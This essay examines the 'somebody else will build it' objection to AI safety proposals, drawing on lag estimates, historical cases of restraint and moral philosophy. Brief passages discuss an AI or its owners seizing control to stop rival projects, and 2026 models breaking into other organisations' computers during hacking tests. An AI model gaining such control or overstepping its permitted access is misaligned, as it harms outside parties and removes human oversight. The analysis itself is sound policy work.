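# The "Somebody Else Will Build It" Objection to AI Safety Proposals

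## What the objection says and which proposals it is aimed at

The "somebody else will build it" objection is an argument against measures that make artificial intelligence (AI) safer but burden whoever adopts them. According to the objection, a developer who accepts the burden will be slower, and a less careful competitor will build the dangerous system anyway, so the sacrifice will achieve nothing or make things worse. The argument matters most to frontier developers, the companies and state projects whose AI systems are among the most capable, because they have a leading position to lose.

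The objection is part of a current debate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival AI firms, soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, recount these events before modelling when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. Early in the paper, they identify the obstacle that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

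### Four premises and two conclusions

Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises.

1. Others can build the system. They have the money, the chips and the people, or soon will.
2. They will build it, whether or not this developer does.
3. Their version will be less safe than this developer's.
4. One developer's restraint does not change any of this.

Anyone who makes this objection has already granted that the system is dangerous. That distinguishes it from several other objections that people often raise with it: that the danger is imaginary, that delay postpones great benefits, and that regulation mostly protects dominant firms. Each of those needs its own answer. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, for example, would reject a costly safeguard even if no competitor existed.

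Premise 3 deserves some suspicion because it is so convenient. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says one of the usual motives for racing (developing at full speed) is the expectation that one's own AI will be safer than the competitor's. Two rivals can both believe this, but at most one of them can be right.

In a harsher variant of premise 4, restraint does change the outcome, but for the worse. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) summarises a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which pressure to slow down works mainly on the people who listen to it. It slows the United States more than other countries, and it discourages the friendliest and most careful companies more than the reckless ones, who then build the technology first. Because this variant is about who responds to pressure, it applies more to campaigns to slow the whole field than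 to a single company choosing a safer design for itself.

From these premises people draw two different conclusions, often without noticing the step from one to the other. The first is "so the safety measure is pointless". The second is "so we must build it first". A developer who believed only the first could save itself the cost of the safeguard, but it could just as well leave the field and do something else, since on that view nothing it does matters much. The second conclusion is a reason to race, and the four premises do not supply it. It needs a fifth:

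5. Arriving first lets a developer protect the world from the systems that arrive later.

Without that premise, a developer who hurries only adds one more dangerous system to a world that was going to get one anyway. Grace compares two responses to the fear that a machine will seize control of the world. One is to try to build another machine that seizes control earlier without destroying anything. The other is to try to keep such machines from existing, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. She finds it odd that people who enthusiastically took up the first project dismissed the second as too ambitious.

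The argument also has a moral gap. One reason Carlsmith gives for dropping out of the race is that a developer may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it anyway. Such a developer can accept all four premises and still drop out, because the objection has force only for people who are weighing consequences.

### The early statement: everyone, most people, or one project

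The fifth premise has a long history. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) worked out what it requires in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008). He sorted strategies for reducing a risk according to how many people have to go along with them.

A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because one defector or a small group can make it fail catastrophically. Yudkowsky called such strategies unworkable but said people propose them anyway. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations. It sometimes works, given decades and a lot of luck. A *local* strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible,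 because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than achieving global political change.

According to Yudkowsky, which of these is available depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. He used "Friendly" for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. The combinations in his chapter are as follows.

| If this is true of powerful AI | then safety takes |
|---|---|
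| The first one cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones | a majoritarian strategy: get most AIs built well |
| The first one cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a single Friendly AI plus human institutions can fend off any number of unFriendly ones | an easy local strategy: get one built well at some point |
| The first one past some threshold can wipe out humanity if unFriendly, and can stop hostile AIs if Friendly | a hard local strategy: get the first one right, on the first try |
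| A single AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building one after another | a unanimous strategy, which will fail |

The objection's two conclusions belong in different rows of the table. "We must build it first" belongs in the third row, which Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect. "The safety measure is pointless" belongs in the fourth, which he compared to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up if you keep dealing. Neither conclusion follows in the first two rows, because a rival's bad system does limited harm there and each well-made system is worth having, whoever finishes first.

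Yudkowsky favored the third row. He thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, though he said he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory. In one of his illustrations, the winning project reaches a decisive technology only six hours before the runner-up. He also thought that planning for a sharp jump was the safer mistake, because if none came, people could still switch to making most AIs Friendly.

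Yudkowsky was pessimistic about stopping a technology. He wrote that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy. People still raise more or less the same objection to proposals for a pause. How well it fits the present depends on how many actors could defect. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI now relies on very large amounts of computing power from one specific supply chain, which gives those who want to restrain it some leverage. Grace complains, while conceding that her diagnosis may be unfair, that people who reason this way treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a rule that would miss some projects as worthless. Yudkowsky's own advice was less absolute than his categories. He suggested asking which technologies we would like to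 arrive before others, given how much we can really speed them up or slow them down.

### Who holds it now

Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) for recent versions of the objection. Andreessen's essay shows that the second conclusion can rest on concerns very different from the premises above. Fortune (2023) reported that he ended with a call "to drive American and Western AI to absolute global dominance", with China as the opponent. He is worried about who wins, so even a perfectly safe Chinese system would not address his concern.

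In Grace's summary, Alexander's version of the objection combines two worries, about whose competence decides whether the world survives and about whose values shape the future if it does. It helps to ask an objector which worry is driving their argument, because evidence that the rival is careful ought to weaken the case for racing if the worry is competence, but will hardly matter if it is values.

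### The proposals, and what they cost

People use the objection against three families of proposals in particular.

The first family of proposals would limit what AI systems can do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), for example, argues for preventing the development of superintelligence and building "tool AI" instead. As Carlsmith describes the plan, it would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025 also belongs to this family, because it is non-agentic, meaning that it would not act in the world in pursuit of goals.

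Another proposal is slower and more careful training. The current example is Amodei's pacing, which means letting capabilities advance only as fast as safety work can keep up. Development continues, but with more time between steps.

A pause goes further and stops the work, at least for a while. In 2025, Scher and others proposed an international treaty to do this. Carlsmith describes it as aimed purely at halting further progress, in a scenario where the United States and China both join willingly.

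The objection in its plain form applies to unilateral restraint, which is slowing, stopping or adding safeguards without any promise that competitors will do the same. The treaty already addresses the objection because it would bind the rivals too, and so does pacing if the leading firms do it together. Against a joint scheme, the objector has to claim instead that somebody will stay out or cheat.

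All these proposals require developers to spend extra time or money, or to give up some capability, a burden usually called the *safety tax*. Careful training mostly takes extra time, while tool AI mostly gives up capability. How much capability is disputed. Aguirre hopes that tools could deliver a large part of what people want from more dangerous systems, while Carlsmith guesses that the trade-offs will be more severe than that.

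A developer with enough of a lead (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability) can accept a delay for safety and still finish first. A limit on capability is harder to absorb, as Yudkowsky's chapter explains for AIs that choose not to grow past a fixed point. If these capped AIs can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent people from building them, they do not reduce the danger from other people's AIs, however early they arrive. A capped system may still avoid the danger that its own developer would otherwise have added.

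If a safety measure doesn't make a developer slower or less capable, adopting it gives competitors no advantage, and the objector can't call it a useless sacrifice. Competitors might still be reckless, and the measure alone doesn't change that, but they no longer have a competitive reason to refuse it. So a good deal of the disagreement over the objection is about how much safety measures slow developers down or make them less capable. Research that reduces these losses answers the objection without anyone having to persuade the objector.

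### An invented case

Some made-up numbers make it easier to see which premise the argument depends on most. In a real case, people would dispute every one of them.

Developer A leads developer B by 3 months and developer C by 9. A could build its ordinary system now, or a safer design that would take 6 months longer. The chance of catastrophe is 2% from A's safer system, 10% from A's ordinary one and 15% from B's. Counting from the day when A's ordinary system could be ready, the possible arrivals are:

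| Month | System | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, ordinary | 10% |
| 3 | B | 15% |
| 6 | A, safer | 2% |
| 9 | C | not given |

The safety tax is 6 months, which is longer than A's lead over B but shorter than its lead over C. If A builds the safer design, B finishes first and C still finishes last. If the tax were 2 months, A could build the safer design, still finish a month before B, and ignore the objection.

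The argument that A should hurry because its 10% risk is lower than B's 15% relies on the fifth premise, that arriving first offers protection. If it protects nobody, B's system appears in month 3 whatever A does. The following calculation leaves C aside and treats the two systems' failures as independent. If A builds its ordinary system, the chance that neither system causes a catastrophe is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the risk is 23.5%. If A takes the extra six months, the chance is 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833, so the risk is 16.7%. Hurrying therefore raises the risk by 6.8 percentage points.

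Now suppose that A's system, if it doesn't go wrong itself, stops B's from ever appearing. Hurrying then carries a 10% risk, while waiting carries at least the 15% risk from B. This reverses the answer from the previous calculation, and the only change is what the first system to arrive can do to the second.

The first calculation also counts against the milder conclusion. B builds its system anyway, as the objector predicted, and A's safer design still removes a good part of the total risk. A's design would be strictly "pointless" only if B's system were certain to end in catastrophe, because then nothing A did could change the total risk. The figures cover only catastrophe, so an official who also cares whether A or B wins has to account for that separately, and should say so.

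An adviser to A would first need to find out whether B and C will really build such systems, and how soon. The next questions, in order, are whether A's restraint would change that, how much of the danger in these percentages comes from competition itself, and whether B would stop if A did. If nobody can tell whether B would stop, A has to work out how far it could slow down alone, and whether it could promise to slow down on condition that B verifiably does too. The fifth premise, that a safe developer could stop the others, comes late in this order because it requires the most. The developer might need a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on everyone else. If it could stop the others, the remaining question is whether any developer should seek that power.

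## Checking whether somebody else will build it, and how soon

The claim that "others will build it" usually can't be checked, because it doesn't specify a builder, a system or a date. An adviser to A could check a more specific claim, such as "B will have a system as capable as ours within three months, even if we hold ours back." The adviser would need to find out whether B has the chips, money, staff and will, how far behind B is today, and how much of B's progress comes from following A. People tend to skip the last question, but it matters because most forecasts for B assume that A carries on. If B relies partly on A's work, B will take longer than forecast once A stops.

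### Chips, money, staff and will

An American frontier developer's nearest rivals are other American companies. They need little checking, because they have the resources to build it and say openly what they are trying to build. They also answer to the same government, so a national rule could slow them all at once. China is the harder case, and the one objectors usually bring up.

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Scott Alexander, whose earlier version of the objection Grace summarised, looked at the count in November 2025 and argued against the objection. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. By comparison, he thinks the cost of safety rules is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to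 Chinese AI?* compares only the top laboratories and puts the computing power of the American ones at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is still far behind Taiwan's TSMC, which relies on lithography machines that only one Dutch company has built. The paper forecasts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. But a chip shortage delays a follower without stopping it, so this evidence is more relevant to when China will build such a system than to whether it will.

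The will to build it is much harder to observe. Alexander describes China's plan as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag of a year or two in the best models, working on domestic chip production for a decade, and meanwhile putting AI to use in factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do. He argues that if China's leaders believed in recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly building more capable successors), they would be far more alarmed at being a year or two behind. He is inferring the state's beliefs from its behaviour, and a company may want the system even if its government has other priorities. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese firms, has long described human-level general AI as its aim.

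### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have tried to measure the lag. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and compares the dates at which different groups of models reach the same level. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson made this comparison in May 2026 for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists their finding. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar comparison for hacking skills alone.

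Other figures are judgements by people with a stake in the issue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate that Amodei published in November 2026. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) includes one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
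| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Two Chinese open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Leading American companies behind one another | "rarely more than a few months" | Amodei, in StanislavKrym |
| Chinese models behind American ones | rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, in StanislavKrym |
| China behind the United States | 6 to 9 months | Sacks, in Axios |

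Epoch AI's figures in the two rows differ, although the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, because they cover different periods. The four-month figure covers only 2026, while the seven-month figure is an average that includes a gap of 14 months. A difference of one month means little, since an earlier Epoch AI analysis put the open-weight lag at three months and the scores are imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, a strong Chinese model, runs from below the score of GPT-5 to above that of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

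AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also tested the models on simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

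That narrowing is weak evidence about whether open models will catch up with the newest closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its comparison can't predict whether open models will repeat them. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that these jumps are hard to match. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

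A more general problem is that nearly all these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Researchers measure the first gap because the second has to be forecast, but a developer deciding whether to slow down needs the second. A follower that is seven months behind by the first measure may need four months to catch up to that level if imitation is easy, or fourteen if the next step requires chips it doesn't have.

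The measured lags may also be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Epoch AI dates a model by its release, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in house for months. But according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Axios, Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. So informed people still disagree about whether the lead is close to nothing or close to a year.

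The ranking of American companies changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The median stay doesn't measure a company's lead over its rivals, because a model can lose first place by a tiny margin or to its own maker's next model. Still, no recent example supports the assumption that a developer could delay six months for safety and stay ahead of every American rival.

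### How much the followers owe to the leader

ChinaTalk calls what followers do "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind someone who blocks the wind. AI companies can draft by reading the leader's papers and blog posts, or by stealing its secrets, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They can also wait a few months and buy the same training data at a fraction of the price.

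Developers who are behind can also train on the outputs of the leader's models, a method called distillation. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that Anthropic had reported that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic judged these to be attempts at distillation.

When a leading company shows that a new capability is possible and that customers will pay for it, it also prompts investors to fund rivals to build the same thing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and calls this a real tension in Anthropic's strategy of leading to set an example.

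People disagree about how much all this helps. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute starts from the 16-fold advantage in computing power, which should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates from experiments, such as DeepSeek's own work on distillation, that copying wins back about six and a half months, or half of that lead. ChinaTalk thinks the true figure for drafting is a bit higher, since distillation is only one part of it.

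*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that a leader's outputs give a new model a useful start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting off access to them would slow it much. This criticism should be taken seriously because, as ChinaTalk concedes, there is little evidence for the six-and-a-half-month figure. But it applies much less to the other kinds of drafting.

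New barriers to distillation may provide a better test of how much it helps Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If distillation saves Chinese developers half a year and the barriers hold, they should fall further behind. Both conditions are uncertain. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures, and anyone running a model can still see the steps it takes when it writes and tests code.

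If followers advance by learning from the leader's models, a pause by the leader slows them too. ChinaTalk gives the example of American laboratories holding back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. If the leader pauses the work itself, however, followers can keep catching up by repeating steps the leader has already taken. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or automated research to remove a sizable part of the United States' lead, though probably not all of it.

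Imitation also stops helping a laboratory once it has nearly caught up with the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* names three ways for laboratories with few chips to keep up: copying the leader's innovations, training on its models' outputs, and finding better algorithms and data faster than the leader does. Only the third could take them past the leader. Followers may need the leader less in future, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, because a follower whose models help with their own training can use the gains from copying to do its own research. MiniMax, one of the three firms in Anthropic's report, says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

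In the invented case, suppose that A's new releases account for a third of B's speed. Without them, B's remaining three months of work would take 3 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 4.5 months, and B would still finish before A's safer system, which is due in month 6. If A's releases account for half of B's speed, B would need six months and the two would finish together. C, nine months behind, would need 13.5 months or 18 under the same two assumptions. These are upper limits, because B and C keep whatever A has already released and can build on each other's releases. B has its own chips and research, so it probably depends on A less than C does, and A's pause is likely to slow its closest rival least.

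### The German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of people building something terrible because they feared a rival would. The fear was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1939. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and Germany had first-rate physicists, heavy industry and access to Czech uranium. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium.

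In early 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale, mostly towards a reactor. The Manhattan Project began that summer, so for nearly all of its duration Germany had already stopped competing to build a bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one.

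Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. In a 1985 essay, he recalled why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

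The scientists had judged Germany's abilities correctly but were mistaken about what it was actually doing, and by the time anyone found out, the project had other reasons to continue. AI developers today have better information because rivals release models that outsiders can test. But outsiders can't test a system that a company or government keeps private, and large projects still build up their own momentum. A developer who speeds up because of a rival could at least write down at the start what evidence would show that the reason no longer holds, and assign somebody to look for it.

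### Technologies that people held back

Valuable technologies don't always get built, so it is worth checking whether somebody else will build a given one. Grace looked for examples and found many where concern about safety or ethics had slowed research or use, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She also found cases of neglect. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

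Genetic changes to human embryos are the case on Grace's list that best fits the objection. As with AI, a country that went ahead while its rivals held back might become more competitive. Grace knows of no explicit agreement between countries not to make such changes, but hardly anyone does it, and when a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there put him in prison. Unlike AI, embryo editing disgusts a great many people, and a state would have to wait a generation for the benefit, while AI already earns money.

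Nuclear weapons are more like AI in their strategic value and in their dependence on scarce inputs that others can monitor (enriched uranium or plutonium for weapons, advanced chips for AI). Countries have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But an unfinished bomb brings in no revenue, whereas each step towards more powerful AI can fund the next. Several of the countries that gave up their programmes could also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

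The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also each abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. An attempt to ban these weapons by treaty failed, which shows that great powers can leave a weapon alone without an agreement, though these three may have done so only because they had better ones. Cases like this are hard to interpret because it is easy to decide afterwards that an abandoned technology was never practical. They are also less well known than failures of arms control, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces.

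Grace chose her examples because they were cases of restraint, so they can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. They do show that a technology can be possible and valuable without being inevitable. Many of the technologies that people gave up were slow and uncertain to produce any benefit, controlled by a single institution, or unpopular with the public. These features are weak or absent in AI, so a forecaster who starts from the historical record should lower the odds of restraint.

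### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Restraint can also fail without anyone noticing. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other states in signing a convention that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and used it to expand its weapons work in secret. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

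In this case "they will build it whatever we do" was true, and for most of two decades the United States couldn't prove it. AI resembles biology in that the same staff and equipment can do harmless or dangerous work. A frontier training run is easier to spot than a fermenter because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but it would become harder to spot if developers learned to do the same with much less. The American decision of 1969 still did not turn out badly for the Americans. They had other means of deterrence, and the secret Soviet arsenal never gave Moscow the upper hand. So even an objector who is right that a rival will build something has to show what the rival would gain from it.

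### How the check goes wrong

When intelligence is incomplete, fear can lead people to overestimate what a rival is building. In the late 1950s American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. Ken Alibek, former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had also secretly continued their biological weapons programme. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found them derelict or converted.

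Another mistake is to infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities. China could be able to train a very powerful model without having decided to, and Alexander's "fast follow" plan would involve many of the same purchases and job advertisements as an all-out race. It is just as weak to infer that a government content to lag today will stay behind, since it could change its mind after one impressive American release. Better evidence would be how a rival divides its scarce chips between training larger models and serving customers, and whether it makes sacrifices elsewhere to get more chips.

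Some predictions also help make themselves true. Szilárd persuaded fellow physicists to stop publishing on fission so that Germany could not learn from them. Grace describes an arrangement in which journals recorded who had made each discovery but withheld the details. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that work on fission had vanished from the foreign journals. He guessed that the Americans were keeping it secret because they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. Soviet spies were also sending warnings, and the American effort became part of the case for a Soviet one.

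A developer who hurries because rivals are coming gives those rivals better models to copy, investors who want a second winner, and a reason to believe that the race is on. If the rivals then arrive early, the forecast looks right, even though the developer's hurry helped bring them there. So A's adviser should ask for two dates for each rival, one if A presses on and one if A holds back. In the invented case, C would arrive in month 9 if A presses on and as late as month 18 if A holds back, assuming that half of C's speed comes from A.

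## Working out what one developer's restraint changes

Suppose A's adviser has checked, and B will build its system in month 3 whatever A does. That still doesn't settle what A should do, because the answer depends on how the dangers of the two systems combine. With the same figures as before (10% for A's ordinary system, 15% for B's, and 2% for A's safer design in month 6), the chance that either company's system causes a catastrophe is:

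| How the risks combine | A builds its ordinary system | A builds the safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first system to arrive matters | 10% | 15% |
| Each system adds its own independent risk | 23.5% | 16.7% |
| Only the first matters, but B may copy A's safer design | 10% | between 2% and 15% |

The top row assumes that if the first system doesn't cause a catastrophe, it prevents all later systems from causing one. It also assumes that B's system would be as effective at this as A's. Under these assumptions, the safer design makes no difference, because it arrives three months after the outcome is decided.

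In the middle row, where neither system affects the other, the safer design saves 6.8 points. The benefit shrinks as the number of rivals grows, and if A faced ten companies like B, the safer design would save only 1.6 points.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the companies train their systems in much the same way, and A's system would fail only in circumstances where B's fails too. The total risk is then 15% whichever design A chooses, so A's sacrifice achieves nothing. Real systems probably share some faults but not others.

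In the bottom row, B sees A's design and adopts it with probability *p*, accepting the six-month delay that comes with it. If B copies the design, A finishes in month 6 and B in month 9, so the first system carries a 2% risk. If B doesn't, B finishes first, with a 15% risk. The risk when A shows restraint is therefore 2*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 13*p* per cent, which is below 10% when *p* is more than 5/13, or about 38%.

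An adviser may not know whether only the first system matters or the risks are independent. Hurrying lowers the risk by 5 points in the first case, provided B won't copy, and raises it by 6.8 points in the second. These effects balance when the chance that only the first system matters is 6.8 ÷ 11.8, or about 58%, so an adviser who thinks it less likely than that should recommend the safer design.

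These figures leave out C, as well as the benefits of AI and the question of who ends up in charge. They are also based on the assumptions that hurrying doesn't make anybody's system more dangerous and that B's date is fixed. The second assumption is doubtful if B learns from A's releases. If B's date moved past month 6, A's safer system would arrive first and the objection would no longer apply to it.

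### Which harms fit which case

The assumption that only the first system matters fits a takeover, in which an AI or its owners gain enough control to stop all later projects. It doesn't seem to apply to much else.

Accidents are closer to independent risks. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, mentioned these break-ins in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). One company's break-ins did not replace the other's, so there would have been fewer in total if either company had contained its models better.

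The claim that "somebody else will" is closest to true for deliberate misuse. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If B's model will help, A's refusal protects the public only until B releases that model, which takes three months in the invented case. The safeguard therefore delays the harm more than it prevents it, though the delay has some value if people use it to prepare.

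### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The calculations cover only the outcomes of A's choice. Many people would say this leaves something out, because "somebody else would have done it" sounds like a poor excuse even when it is true. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse through the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better to drop the research, but points out, correctly, that if he refuses the job someone else will take it. Glover observes that a hired killer or a guard at Belsen could offer the same defence, and hardly anyone would accept it from them. Yet he thinks people who judge acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

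Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the argument. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to describe the act in full. So the scientist should ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person was waiting to take it instead, and the answer is the same as before. Ignoring what other people will do can give a different answer, but it can also be disastrous. Glover's example is a state in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be good if every state did, and is then destroyed because no other state followed.

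Glover finds more promise in the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that his replacement might never have chosen to do. If he refuses on principle, he makes weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. In a run on a currency, one of his examples, each person who stops buying gives others a reason to stop. He doesn't claim that side effects always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better, on balance, to accept the job.

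A related excuse is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small. The pressure AI companies put on one another to hurry seems to be a harm of this kind.

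Two replies to Glover don't depend on consequences. One comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that it matters what part I play in a bad outcome, and not only whether it happens. Glover calls a version of this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover suspects that people who follow it keep themselves free of guilt while others suffer for it. He also thinks it relies on a doubtful distinction between causing harm and letting it happen. A developer who refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another developer will, is following this principle.

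The other reply is about fairness. If six people can push a car uphill and a seventh just watches, the others have to push harder. Glover accepts that complaint but sees no similar unfairness in staying home on election day, because it doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, objects that unfairness can be bad even if it burdens nobody. The complaint against a developer who races while others hold back doesn't depend on that stronger claim, because racing makes the others' caution harder to maintain, much as the seventh person's watching makes the car harder to push.

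### Replacements and additions

William MacAskill carefully defends the excuse in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He argues that the difference a worker makes is the gap between what she does and what her replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, she adds one. The same subtraction applies to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company who gives much of her salary to good causes may do good overall, because the company would have produced its emissions without her. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews.

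MacAskill requires that the worker do no more harm than her replacement would, or else that she bring about a much greater good and cause the harm only as a side effect. He excludes careers such as contract killing. So even on his account, an act isn't permissible just because someone else would have done it. That fact removes or weakens one objection to the act, but the worker still needs a reason in favor of it. He also warns that she may absorb her colleagues' values and keep the money, and suggests that she announce her plans publicly so that backing out would embarrass her.

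The subtraction is hard to do in practice. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Benjamin Todd pointed out that the replacement leaves another job, which a third person fills, and so on down a chain. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours retreated from its earlier use of the replaceability argument. It said that anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis to be confident of it, and that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not very replaceable.

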